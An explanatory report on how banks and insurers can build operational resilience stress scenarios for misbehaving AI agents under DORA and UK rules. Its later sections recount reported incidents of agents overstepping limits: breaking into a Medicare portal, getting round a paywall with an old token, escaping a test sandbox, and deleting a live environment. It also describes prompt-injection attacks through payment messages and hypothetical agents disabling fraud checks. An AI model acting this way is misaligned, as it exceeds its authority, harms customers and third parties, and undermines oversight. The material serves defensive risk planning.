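# Operational resilience stress scenarios for misbehaving AI agents

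## What resilience scenarios and AI agents are

Operational resilience is a financial firm's ability to keep its vital services running during a disruption and to restore any that fail. Regulators in the United Kingdom and the European Union require banks, insurers and other financial firms to demonstrate it. Firms do this largely by testing themselves against scenarios, which are detailed accounts of something going wrong, such as a data centre flooding, a software update failing or criminals locking the customer database. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as databases, payment systems or email. Agents add another kind of scenario because their actions can do damage that nobody at the firm intended and no outsider caused.

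Official concern about this has grown quickly. In April, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that financial firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that would endanger the whole system, but that the risk was likely to rise, perhaps rapidly. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, wrote in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had further shown how difficult it is to align and control agents, both singly and in groups.

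### From the service outwards

Resilience work starts with a service, then examines what supports it. UK regulators call a service an "important business service" if its disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers, the firm, markets or financial stability. The nearest term in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is "critical or important function", which means a function whose disruption would materially impair a financial entity or its compliance.

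Customer payments, such as rent sent to a landlord through the bank's app, are an everyday case. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects a firm to keep a fairly short list of such services, each with an identifiable user outside the firm, so payroll does not belong on it. The PRA's *Operational resilience* does include internal work in the chain behind a service when the service cannot run without it, as when a trade needs clearance from the risk department. An agent that sorts out held payments is in the same position, because customers' payments depend on it even though customers never see it.

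The bank next maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information the service needs. For payments, the map would include the app and its login, the ledger of balances, the fraud and sanctions checks, the connection to the payment network, the staff who review doubtful cases, and the suppliers behind any of these. Agents are easy to leave off the map. Shelby (2026) observes in *The AI Resilience Gap* that AI often enters a firm inside a vendor's product, or through a delivery team that builds it into a workflow, without anyone recording it in the resilience register.

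A firm then sets an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption to an important business service that it has decided it can tolerate, including a time limit. To find that limit, a bank can suppose that payments have stopped, regardless of the cause or its likelihood, and lengthen the stoppage until the harm becomes serious. The tolerance may also include other measures, such as the number or value of payments affected. *Operational resilience* (2026), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), places the limit where any further disruption could cause intolerable harm to even one client or threaten the markets. According to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*, its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) also expects the financial system as a whole to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due.

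Finally, the bank tests whether it can stay within its tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, meaning ones that are bad enough to threaten the tolerance and possible given the bank's systems and risks. The FCA gives the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare as examples. The test assumes the disruption has already happened, because the PRA wants firms to concentrate on response and recovery. The PRA also wants firms to run some scenarios in which they expect to exceed the tolerance, since managers learn from seeing where a service fails.

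### Scenarios, exercises and capital tests

A scenario is an account of events. A stress test uses a scenario to examine how a firm, or a group of firms, would respond and recover. *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* (Baudino, 2026) explains that such a test assumes the preventive measures have failed. A penetration test simulates an attack on live systems to find weaknesses an intruder could exploit. DORA requires some firms to undergo a demanding version, the threat-led penetration test (TLPT), which imitates real attackers. In a sector exercise, many firms and the authorities rehearse a crisis together. The UK's main sector exercise, SIMEX, takes place every two years.

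Readers may know the term "stress test" from bank capital, where it has a different meaning. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) applied a five-year scenario to seven banking groups, in which house prices fall by 28%, unemployment reaches 8.5% and the Bank's interest rate rises to 8%. The test measured the banks' combined common equity tier 1 ratio, which compares their strongest form of capital with their risk-weighted assets. Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025) reported that this ratio fell from 14.5% to a low of 11% in the scenario. Supervisors use such results when setting the capital buffers that banks must hold.

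Baudino notes that an operational test lacks a single quantitative measure, that authorities do not typically run it as a pass/fail exercise, and that balance-sheet indicators are unsuitable for it. A bank with ample capital can still be unable to send a payment. The European Central Bank (2024) stated that the results of its test of how banks would cope with a cyber-attack would not affect its Pillar 2 Guidance, the extra capital it recommends to each bank.

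### How an agent carries out a task

An AI agent is built around a model that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or make a payment on its own, so the firm or its supplier surrounds it with ordinary software that runs a loop. The software sends the model its instructions, the task and a list of tools. The model returns either an answer or a detailed request to use one of the tools. The software carries out the request using credentials, which are passwords, keys or digital tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. It then adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next request. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is complete, or when the software reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) treated this ability to chain actions together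 autonomously as the step beyond systems that create content on request.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to clear held payments. A customer has tried to pay a builder £1,840, and the bank's screening software has stopped the payment because the name the customer typed does not match the name on the account. The agent's instructions allow it to settle cases of up to £5,000. It may release a payment if checks on the account find no problems and the customer confirms, and it must pass anything doubtful to staff. The agent makes six tool calls to handle this case.

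| Tool call | What the bank means the agent to do | What its credentials also permit |
|---|---|---|
| Open the case | Read the case assigned to it | Read every held payment in the bank |
| Look up past payments | See whether this customer has paid the builder before | See any customer's transactions |
| Check the payee | Compare the typed name with the account's real name | Mark any payee as verified |
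| Message the customer | Ask for confirmation | Send any text to any customer |
| Release the payment | Release this £1,840 | Release any held payment of any size, or change the rules that hold payments |
| Close the case | Record what it did and why | Edit the notes on any case |

The middle column shows the agent's delegated authority, meaning the actions a firm intends it to take, as distinct from those its credentials allow. The two columns can differ without anyone intending it. Banks commonly attach permissions to job roles, and an agent that takes over part of a team's work may inherit the whole team's access. A payment system will release £400,000 if it receives a valid credential and a properly formed request for that amount. The £5,000 limit exists only in the model's instructions, which the model usually but not always follows. If the bank builds the same limit into the payment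 system, it applies whatever the model produces.

An agent's blast radius, meaning the accounts, records, systems or customers that its wrong actions can reach, therefore depends more on the right-hand column than on the instructions. Shelby recommends that firms treat AI components like any other software that needs access, with narrow credentials that expire quickly and tight restrictions on outgoing connections.

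### Three ways an agent can go wrong

Unauthorised access is an agent's use of a system, record or credential that the firm has not given it permission to use. For example, the payee check might fail because the checking service is down. The agent then searches a shared folder for another way to check the payee, finds an engineer's password in an old script, and uses it to query the payee database directly. The builder may well get the right amount on time, but the bank has lost control over who can access its database.

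Goal overreach occurs when an agent pursues its assigned task through actions beyond what the person or firm authorised. An agent told to empty the queue by evening might switch off the name-matching rule. The screening software then stops holding mismatched payments, and no more of them join the queue. The agent's own credentials permit the change, so the access log shows a valid user altering a setting.

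A cascade is a failure in which one wrong action causes others in further systems, agents or firms. For example, if a bank's agent marks a fraudster's account as verified, the screening software lets later payments to it through, and a second agent tells customers who ask that the payee is genuine. Customers of other banks that use the same record may lose money too. Each later step is reasonable given the information available at that point, so the chain is hard to notice from inside any one system. A cascade can also involve only one agent, whose later tool calls carry an early mistake from system to system.

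These failures can occur together, and an agent that overreaches may do so by taking access it lacks. Firms benefit from distinguishing them because they require different controls. Better-kept passwords would have stopped the agent from gaining access through its search of the shared folder, but would not have fixed the name-matching rule, which needed a second person's approval or a narrower role for the agent. None of these controls stops a false "verified" mark from spreading once it is in the record. The definitions do not depend on motive, because an agent that misreads an instruction can do the same harm as one that pursues a target too hard.

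### Attackers, outages and herding

Much of the official work on AI and financial resilience concerns dangers other than misbehaving agents, such as outside attackers who use AI. Breeden told the Treasury Committee that an industry taskforce had published two severe but plausible scenarios of that kind for firms to use. In such an attack, the bank has to find an intruder and shut them out. A misbehaving agent belongs to the bank or its supplier, usually holds valid credentials, and may also be doing useful work, so shutting it out can interrupt that work. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a payment reference, and the agent acts on them. The bank then has to both deal with an attacker and stop its own agent.

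In a model outage, the supplier's model stops responding and so does the agent, held payments pile up, and staff take over the queue. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) sorts operational incidents by origin into internal failures, disruption at third parties and external shocks. Under this scheme, an outage at the model's supplier is third-party disruption, while the failure of an agent the bank runs itself is internal. A supplier's agent that corrupts the bank's records would also count as third-party disruption, although it has little in common with an outage. Sorting incidents by origin helps to settle who must act, but it does not distinguish a service that has stopped from one that is running wrongly.

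Herding is a problem of markets. Trading agents at many firms might respond to the same news by all selling at once. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the FPC examined this possibility in its November assessment, along with the strain it could put on liquidity, the ease with which firms can raise cash or trade. Every agent in such a sell-off may stay within its delegated authority while every firm's services work normally. Breeden's letter describes plans to bring AI scenarios into cyber and operational testing, and a separate project to simulate trading agents. Herding and misbehaviour can still overlap, since Breeden also warned that herding could be worse if agents' objectives drift from the original goals.

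### When the service stays up

Ordinary resilience scenarios mostly assume that the firm loses the use of some resource. The PRA suggests making them harsher by putting more resources out of action, or by keeping a resource out of action for longer. A misbehaving agent can cause harm while everything is still running. For example, customers can open the app, payments leave within seconds and the monitoring screens show green, but some of the money goes to the wrong people. If the firm sets its tolerance only in hours of outage, this harm would not count as a breach.

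Shelby argues that AI makes this sort of failure normal, and gives the example of a credit model that scores every application on time while its decisions grow steadily worse. The example is stylised and concerns slow decay in a scoring model. Agents make the problem harder because their errors are actions, which can spread at machine speed before a person steps in.

UK policy already leaves room for such cases. The PRA regards a service that continues with insufficient integrity as outside its impact tolerance, and accepts that keeping a service going can sometimes do more harm than suspending it. The PRA does not say how many wrong payments are too many. Shelby would have firms decide this in advance by setting what amounts to a correctness tolerance, the amount of wrong output or wrong action at which a service counts as failed even though it is still running. Recovery also differs from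 recovery after an outage, when the bank has to get payments moving again. After a day of wrong releases, the bank may first have to halt payments that are moving normally, work out which completed payments were wrong, and ask other banks to return money that their customers may already have spent.

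## What DORA and the UK rules require, and what they leave out

The testing duties in DORA and the UK rules do not mention AI agents, but several of the scenario types that the rules list could include an agent failure. How well an agent failure fits depends on the wording, because some provisions apply whenever a service goes wrong, while others apply only when something stops working or someone attacks.

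DORA (Regulation 2022/2554) has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers twenty types of financial entity, including banks, insurers, payment firms and trading venues. The European Commission adds detail through delegated regulations known as technical standards. The standards on continuity planning (2024/1774) and incident classification (2024/1772) came into force on 15 July 2024, and the standard on threat-led penetration testing, or TLPT (2025/1190), followed on 8 July 2025.

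In the UK, the FCA sets its rules in SYSC 15A of its Handbook, and the PRA explains what it expects of banks and insurers in supervisory statement SS1/21. Both took effect on 31 March 2022. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their impact tolerances.

### What counts as an incident in DORA

DORA defines an incident related to information and communication technology (ICT) as an unplanned event, or series of linked events, that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. The event does not need an attacker, because malice is required only for the narrower category of cyber-attack. The definition of a critical or important function also refers to "defective" performance, so it covers functions that run badly as well as functions that stop.

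An agent that marks a fraudster's account as verified has put false data into the bank's records, which clearly fits the definition of an incident. It is harder to classify a payment that the agent releases above its limit, using credentials that allow it. Nobody broke in, the ledger accurately records what happened, and a bank could argue that its systems stayed secure. For banks and payment firms, DORA largely closes this gap with a separate definition of payment-related incidents, which covers any unplanned event that harms payment services or payment data, "whether ICT-related or not". That definition would not cover an insurer's agent that approves claims beyond its authority.

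### Continuity plans

Most agent scenarios would fit under Article 11 of DORA, which requires firms to test their continuity, response and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. Giving an agent a new tool or a new underlying model could be such a change. DORA does not specify when it would count as one, and a supplier may update a model without the firm changing anything.

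Article 25 of the continuity standard, also on EUR-Lex, requires these tests to use severe but plausible scenarios, include suppliers' services where relevant, and challenge the assumptions behind the plans. Article 26 lists nine groups of scenarios, from power cuts to insider attacks. One group covers a function whose quality "deteriorates to an unacceptable level". Of the EU and UK rules, this one most clearly covers an agent that keeps payments moving but sends some of them to the wrong people. The firm has to decide what level is unacceptable.

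The standard is less useful on recovery, because it mostly describes recovery from an outage. Firms must set a recovery time objective, the deadline for restoring a function, and a recovery point objective, a limit on how much recent data they can lose. All but the smallest must also practise switching to backup systems. But if the backup site runs the same agent with the same instructions and credentials, switching to it restarts the problem. Restoring last night's data does not help if the agent began making false entries last week. Article 12(7) of DORA fits this case better, since it requires firms to check and reconcile data after an incident, including data they rebuild from outside parties. For wrongly released payments, the bank would have to compare its records with those of the receiving banks.

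The continuity standard also contains preventive rules that apply to agents. Article 21 requires firms to give users only the access they need and to review access to critical systems at least every six months. Article 17 requires those who approve a system change to be independent of those who request or make it, which should stop an agent on its own from switching off the name-matching rule. Article 20 requires a unique account for each member of staff and requires firms to identify the systems that access their information, but it does not specify one account per agent. If several agents share an account, investigators may be unable to tell which one released a payment. A resilience scenario should assume that at least one of these controls has failed, because the firm would otherwise have little to recover from.

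### The testing programme

Articles 24 and 25 require a wider testing programme. Firms other than microenterprises must run appropriate tests at least yearly on all ICT systems that support critical or important functions. The testers must be independent, but they can come from inside or outside the firm. Article 25's examples include scenario-based tests, end-to-end tests, source code reviews and penetration tests.

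These are only examples, so a firm can add tests designed for agents. It could run an assumed-failure test, which assumes the agent has misbehaved and measures the firm's response, or an elicitation test, which runs the real agent repeatedly to see how often it misbehaves. But a firm could also meet the article without running either. For example, a source code review would examine the software around the model and might find nothing wrong with that software. An end-to-end test might send one held payment through the agent and pass, even though the agent mishandles one case in every few hundred.

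### Classifying and reporting incidents

Article 18 lists the factors that determine how serious an incident is, including the clients and transactions affected, duration, data losses and cost. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets thresholds for them. A firm must report an incident as "major" if it affects critical services and meets at least two of the thresholds. These include a duration of more than 24 hours, downtime of more than two hours, costs above €100,000, and an effect on more than 10% of the service's clients or average daily transactions.

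The classification rules deal fairly well with a service that stays up but works incorrectly. Suppose an agent switches off the name-matching rule on Monday morning and staff notice on Wednesday. The service never went down, but the incident lasted about 48 hours, because the standard measures duration from when the incident occurred rather than when staff detected it. If refunds and overtime take the cost above €100,000, the bank must report it.

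The rules deal less well with an agent that uses access it was not given. Successful, malicious and unauthorised access to critical systems counts as a major incident on its own if it could lead to data losses. If an intruder uses an engineer's password to query the payee database, the bank must report the intrusion even before it knows of any damage. If the bank's own agent makes the same query with the same password, the access is unauthorised but not malicious, so the incident has to meet two other thresholds to count as major. A single afternoon of queries probably would not meet them, and supervisors would then not hear about a failure that could have been much worse if the agent had used a different password.

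Repeated small failures are more likely to reach the authorities. The European Commission requires most firms to treat incidents as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months and together meet the criteria for a major incident. But the firm first has to recognise the common cause, which may be difficult if separate teams log an agent's errors as unrelated mistakes.

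### Leaving a supplier

Many agents will come from suppliers or depend on a supplier's model. Under Article 28 of DORA, a financial firm that uses outside ICT services remains fully responsible for its own compliance. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm must have a tested exit strategy. The strategy must consider a decline in service quality as well as a complete failure, so it can cover a supplier's agent that still responds but handles cases badly.

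An exit strategy is a plan for moving to another provider or bringing the work in-house while services continue. That could take months, whereas the bank may need to stop a misbehaving agent within minutes. Leaving the supplier also doesn't reverse the agent's earlier actions, and a replacement product may use the same underlying model. Article 30 is more immediately helpful because it requires contracts to oblige the supplier to assist with incidents involving its service, free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand.

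### The UK rules

The FCA's *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing* (2022) requires firms to test whether they can stay within their impact tolerances across adverse circumstances that vary in nature, severity and duration. Its guidance suggests five kinds of scenario "among other things":

- corruption, deletion or manipulation of critical data
- unavailability of facilities or key people
- unavailability of critical third-party services
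- disruption to other market participants
- loss or reduced provision of technology.

An agent's false "verified" mark fits under data corruption. A vendor's agent that is available but acts wrongly does not fit the third-party wording. However, the list is not exhaustive, so a firm could still include it.

The UK rules require firms to repeat their tests regularly, after making improvements, and after a material change to the business, its important services or its tolerances. A bank might replace the model inside its payments agent without regarding that as a change to its business. DORA is more likely to cover the replacement because it requires testing after a substantive change to supporting systems.

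The FCA's *SYSC 15A.2 Operational resilience requirements* can help a firm decide whether to stop an agent. Firms should generally not stay within a tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients, and they may resume a degraded service when the benefits outweigh those of waiting for a full repair. The bank could therefore halt its agent and have staff clear held payments by hand, even if customers wait longer. The FCA expects firms to notify it of any failure to meet a tolerance.

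SS1/21 (PRA, 2022) adds that firms must be able to stay within their tolerances whether or not they rely on third parties. The PRA also expects them to consider related services that share resources, which would matter if one agent platform handled both held payments and fraud claims. It is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as a reason for missing a tolerance, but it accepts that rapid technological change may be one, because improvements take time. A bank that has recently adopted agents might rely on that allowance for a while, but it would still need a plan to fix the weakness.

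### Suppliers that many firms share

The UK's critical third parties regime, in force since 1 January 2025, covers suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury designates these suppliers, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the services they provide to financial firms. The regulators' expectations, set out in SS6/24, include scenario testing by the supplier itself. Such a test could examine a fault in one model that affects agents at many banks at once, which no single bank can test properly.

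The duties apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated. *Cyber resilience in financial services*, which the law firm BCLP wrote after new reporting rules appeared in March 2026, reports that the Treasury was still preparing designations. A company that provides the model behind many banks' agents has no duties under the regime until the Treasury designates it. Banks' own duties apply in the meantime, but a bank may have little power to make a large AI company take part in its tests.

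The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England issued the reporting rules on 18 March 2026. According to BCLP, the rules create a single regime in which firms report serious cyber and operational incidents through one portal and provide structured information about their critical suppliers. Because the rules cover operational incidents, a serious agent failure can be reportable even if no attacker was involved. The supplier information could help the authorities see which firms depend on the same AI company. It would reveal less about an agent a bank built itself, and firms file incident reports only after something has gone wrong.

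The table sets out where each provision could accommodate an agent scenario.

| Provision | Agent failure it can carry | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| DORA Article 11, with standard 2024/1774 | An agent sends payments to the wrong people while the service runs | A measure of unacceptable quality; the risk that a backup runs the same agent |
| DORA Articles 24 and 25 | Any agent failure, through scenario-based or repeated tests | A duty to test how the agent itself behaves |
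| DORA Articles 26 and 27, with standard 2025/1190 | An outsider takes control of an agent or steals its credentials | An agent that misbehaves without an attacker |
| DORA Article 18, with standard 2024/1772 | Wrong actions that last more than a day and prove costly | Brief unauthorised access by the firm's own agent |
| DORA Article 28 | A supplier's agent gets steadily worse | An immediate stop and the reversal of past actions |
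| SYSC 15A | An agent corrupts payee records | A supplier's service that is available but wrong; a clear duty to retest after a model change |
| SS1/21 | An agent disrupts several services that share it | A compulsory limit on wrong actions |
| Critical third parties regime, SS6/24 | One model's fault affects many firms | Suppliers the Treasury has not designated; agents built in-house |
| UK incident-reporting rules of March 2026 | A serious operational failure without an attacker | Weaknesses that have not yet caused a serious incident |

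### Whether time limits miss wrong actions

The PRA's *Operational Resilience Requirements* oblige every firm to state how long it can tolerate a disruption, "in addition to any other relevant metrics". The firm decides which other metrics are relevant, so it can still set a tolerance based on time alone.

Suppose a bank sets a 24-hour limit on disruption to customer payments. Its agent begins releasing payments wrongly at 9 a.m., and staff stop it at 3 p.m. If the bank counts only outages, there was no disruption. The PRA's view that a service without sufficient integrity is outside its tolerance suggests counting from the first wrong release, which gives a disruption of six hours, still well inside the limit. Neither count measures the harm, which depends on how many payments the agent could reach and how quickly it worked.

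Adding volume or value to the tolerance helps only if the bank counts the right thing. The PRA's examples are a number of interrupted transactions and a service falling below a certain percentage of its normal capacity. Wrong payments are not interrupted, and a bank can send them while running at full capacity. The bank would need to count the wrong payments, which is the purpose of a correctness tolerance.

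The PRA also has firms set tolerances for a single disruption, regardless of how often disruptions occur. An agent that misdirects a few payments every day might therefore never exceed the tolerance, even though the losses keep growing. DORA's rule on recurring incidents deals with a similar problem, but it applies only to reporting.

The gap therefore lies in what firms have to measure. UK policy lets them set tolerances for wrong actions, and the FCA tells them to consider clients' financial losses and data integrity when they do. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication effective practices cyber response and recovery* (2025) reported that, according to the regulators, the most mature firms had considered measures beyond duration, such as value and volume. This observation was about cyber-attacks and mainly concerned large and complex firms. If only the most mature of those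 had looked beyond duration, many others probably had not.

### Whether a TLPT needs an attacker

Articles 26 and 27 of DORA require selected firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test (TLPT) at least every three years, covering several or all of their critical or important functions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* generally applies this requirement to systemically important banks, the largest payment firms and insurers, and key market infrastructure. The active part of the test lasts at least 12 weeks, and the staff who defend the firm's systems do not know about it.

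First, a specialist company studies who might attack the firm and proposes scenarios. The firm chooses at least three, and the testers write a plan for carrying them out. For each scenario, the plan must describe the simulated attacker and their "intent, motivation and goals". The standard form of the test would easily cover an outsider who uses a prompt injection to control the agent, but it does not cover an agent that has misread an instruction, because no attacker is involved.

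The European Commission allows one scenario that is not based on current intelligence about attackers and may involve a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat". A bank could propose giving the testers the payment agent's credentials and having them imitate an agent exceeding its task, by trying to release payments above its limit or change a screening rule. This would test whether staff notice harmful actions by a valid user and how quickly they stop them. It would be an awkward use of the rules, because the plan would still have to describe an attacker and the authority overseeing the test would have to approve it.

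Even then, the test would not show whether the real agent would take those actions, or how often. Testers are not allowed to deliberately interrupt critical functions or make uncontrolled changes to the firm's systems, so they could not let a large number of wrong payments leave the bank. The bank's staff would also be practising against people who pause to plan their next move, whereas an agent may repeat the same mistake across thousands of cases.

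The suspicion about TLPT is therefore largely correct, although the test can still reveal weaknesses in detection and containment that an agent failure would also expose. The scenario-based tests in Article 25 are better suited to an agent that misbehaves without an attacker, because they do not require a motive. A firm already running a TLPT could also use the joint exercise between testers and defenders at the end to cover issues that the live phase could not test.

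### Whether existing scenarios are enough

Firms can reasonably object that they do not need a separate scenario for misbehaving agents. They already test for corrupted data, which covers false records, and for supplier failure, which covers a vendor's faulty product. The PRA tells them to ignore the cause of a disruption when they set a tolerance. A bank that can correct its records after a bad software update should also be able to correct them after an agent makes the same false entries.

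The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the FCA does not intend to introduce AI-specific rules and expects firms to manage AI through existing frameworks. In May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience, which they said was not intended to introduce new expectations (FCA, 2026).

The objection is largely right about the law. The FCA's list of scenarios is not exhaustive, and DORA's list covers unacceptable quality whatever the cause. A separate legal category for each new technology would soon become outdated. Much of the bank's response would also be familiar, since it has to tell customers, correct records and pay refunds whether a person, a program or an agent caused the damage.

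The case for ignoring the cause of a disruption is weaker when a firm has to write the scenario, because the cause affects what staff must do. A data-corruption exercise can begin with a database that is already damaged and getting no worse. If an agent is responsible, it may still be making false entries while investigators work out which of the bank's many valid users is behind them. Stopping the agent may leave thousands of held payments for a team that has shrunk since the agent was introduced. Restoring the database, even perfectly, does not recover money that has left the bank or correct what the agent has told customers.

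Supplier scenarios have a different weakness, which is that a plan triggered when a supplier's service stops responding will not start if the supplier's agent still responds but does the wrong thing. Someone has to recognise the bad results and have the authority to disconnect a product that appears to work. DORA's references to declining quality should prompt firms to plan for this, but the FCA's example covers only unavailability.

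The insider attack, one of the scenarios in the continuity standard, is probably the closest existing match for a misbehaving agent. A dishonest employee also has valid access and can make harmful actions look routine, so insider-attack plans to revoke credentials and review past actions would be useful. But investigators who look for someone with a motive, or for money flowing to one person, may find neither. They may also have to check every other copy of the agent, because copies with the same model and instructions may make the same mistake.

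Existing scenario types are therefore enough if firms adapt them. A bank could use a data-corruption scenario in which the agent is still running, holds valid credentials and has already sent some payments out of the bank. Managers would have to decide whether to stop the agent and accept the backlog. An exercise that starts after someone has removed the cause would test only part of the response. Adapting scenarios this way is a smaller change than the AI-specific stress tests that Parliament's Treasury Committee has called for, and firms can do it under the current rules.

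UK regulators could encourage it without creating a new duty. Their joint consultation on cyber risk guidance is open until 26 February 2027, and respondents could ask for an example in which a firm's own agent causes harm while using valid credentials. If the final guidance deals only with attackers, firms will still have to work out how their existing scenarios apply to agents.

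## When one agent uses access it was not given or exceeds its task

A bank usually notices an agent failure at the end, when it finds a wrong payment or a missing record. To write a scenario, someone has to reconstruct what triggered the behaviour, which permissions the agent had, what it did with them, how and when anyone found out, and what harm followed. Real incidents can supply most of these details, and model developers began publishing them in 2026.

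OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, included six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company had published 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the company's Claude models, followed on 9 October. Many of these cases come from tests in which a model works through set tasks, often without the safeguards that customers get. A scenario writer needs to know the setting of each case to judge how plausible similar behaviour would be at a bank.

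### Credentials that open too much

An agent can access data without authorisation by using credentials it already has. For example, a bank's agent that clears held payments may have credentials that open every customer's transactions. If a payment to a builder is unclear, the agent might search all of those transactions to see who else has paid that builder. The results go to the model, so if a supplier hosts the model, the records also leave the bank.

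Nothing in this sequence raises an alarm, because the agent's credentials are valid. Unless the bank compares what the agent reads with the cases assigned to it, the bank may have no chance to notice the problem until the six-monthly access review under DORA's continuity standard. The customer gets the right payment on time, but other customers' privacy is harmed, and the harm grows with every case the agent handles the same way.

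Excess permissions can also contribute to an outage. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025. The newspaper's sources said the agent deleted the environment it was working on to recreate it, and customers lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the outage to user error instead, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It also said that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that the outage was small, affecting only a cost-tracking service in one region.

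Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. Its claim that the agent's involvement was a coincidence is weaker, since an engineer with the same access might well have chosen a smaller repair than deleting a live environment. If permissions were the whole cause, a bank needs to review its access roles. If the newspaper's account is right, the bank also needs to check what its agent does when deletion is the quickest way to finish a task.

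### Text that redirects the agent

Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one body of text, with no fully reliable way to distinguish them. An attacker could target the held-payments agent by putting instructions in fields such as the payment reference, the payee's name or the customer's reply to a request for confirmation.

Suppose a fraudster has tricked a customer into sending money, and the bank's software holds the payment because the names do not match. The fraudster persuades the customer to paste a prepared reply into the bank's message box. Text in the reply causes the bank's AI agent to mark the account as verified, which its credentials let it do for any payee. The agent releases the payment and records an ordinary confirmation. The bank will probably find out when the customer complains, and by then the money may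 have left the account that received it.

In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed the same weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read a user's email and files. Because of the flaw, called EchoLeak, a single incoming email could cause the assistant to send out private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

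Blocking the sender stops only part of such an attack, because the same text may be in other open cases that the agent has yet to read. The bank also has to pause the agent, search the queue for the text and recheck cases the agent has already closed. But none of the four categories in Anthropic's October report involves an outsider's instructions, so a bank that prepares only for hostile text would miss all of them.

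### An agent that finds its own way in

The clearest case of an agent getting around a restriction by itself happened in Australia on 19 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health body, the agent turned to a statistics portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

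The agent had no account or password for the portal's internal files, but the public reporting page had a flaw that let a visitor run instructions on the server. The agent used this flaw to read parts of the program files and settings and to create a small test file. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information.

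Neither organisation noticed at the time. OpenAI's security team had logged the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. A bank's systems might be the target of someone else's agent, or its own agent might break into a credit reference agency while looking for information about a payee.

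An agent can get around an access restriction without breaking in. Anthropic was using Claude for an internal statistics project that needed public data. The state of Georgia charged a fee for vote counts, but an old version of its website issued visitors an access token (a digital pass). Claude requested one and retrieved the counts without paying. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) quotes the company as saying that nobody had asked the model to do this. Claude did not reach individual voters' records. The case is relevant to banks because it arose in ordinary office work, and banks also often leave old web pages and interfaces running after replacing them, where an agent can find them.

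Similar behaviour occurred in Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the October report, describes a model that found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to query the server directly. When a scientific tool on a university's website returned an error, another model exploited a flaw in the site to run the calculation on the university's server.

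In a more serious case in July, an OpenAI agent undergoing a test of hacking skill broke out of its test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ORX, an association through which financial firms share information about operational risk, reports that the models combined several weaknesses to reach the internet and steal the solution to the test. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) adds that the agent used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. An agent could get into a bank's systems just as easily with a password that an engineer had left in a shared folder.

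Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four comparable incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and another attacked a company's website in four separate runs.

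Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, so a mistaken belief about the setting does not fully explain this behaviour. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. That seems fair for the hacking exercises, and a bank should be cautious about basing a payments scenario on them. The Medicare, Georgia and university cases are harder to dismiss, because each began with a request for information.

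### Instructions that leave too much open

Goal overreach can begin with an instruction that seems clear to the person who wrote it. A manager tells the held-payments agent to empty the queue by evening and assumes, without saying so, that it will still pass doubtful cases to staff. The agent's credentials let it release any payment. If it releases the doubtful ones too, the queue is empty by evening and the task looks complete.

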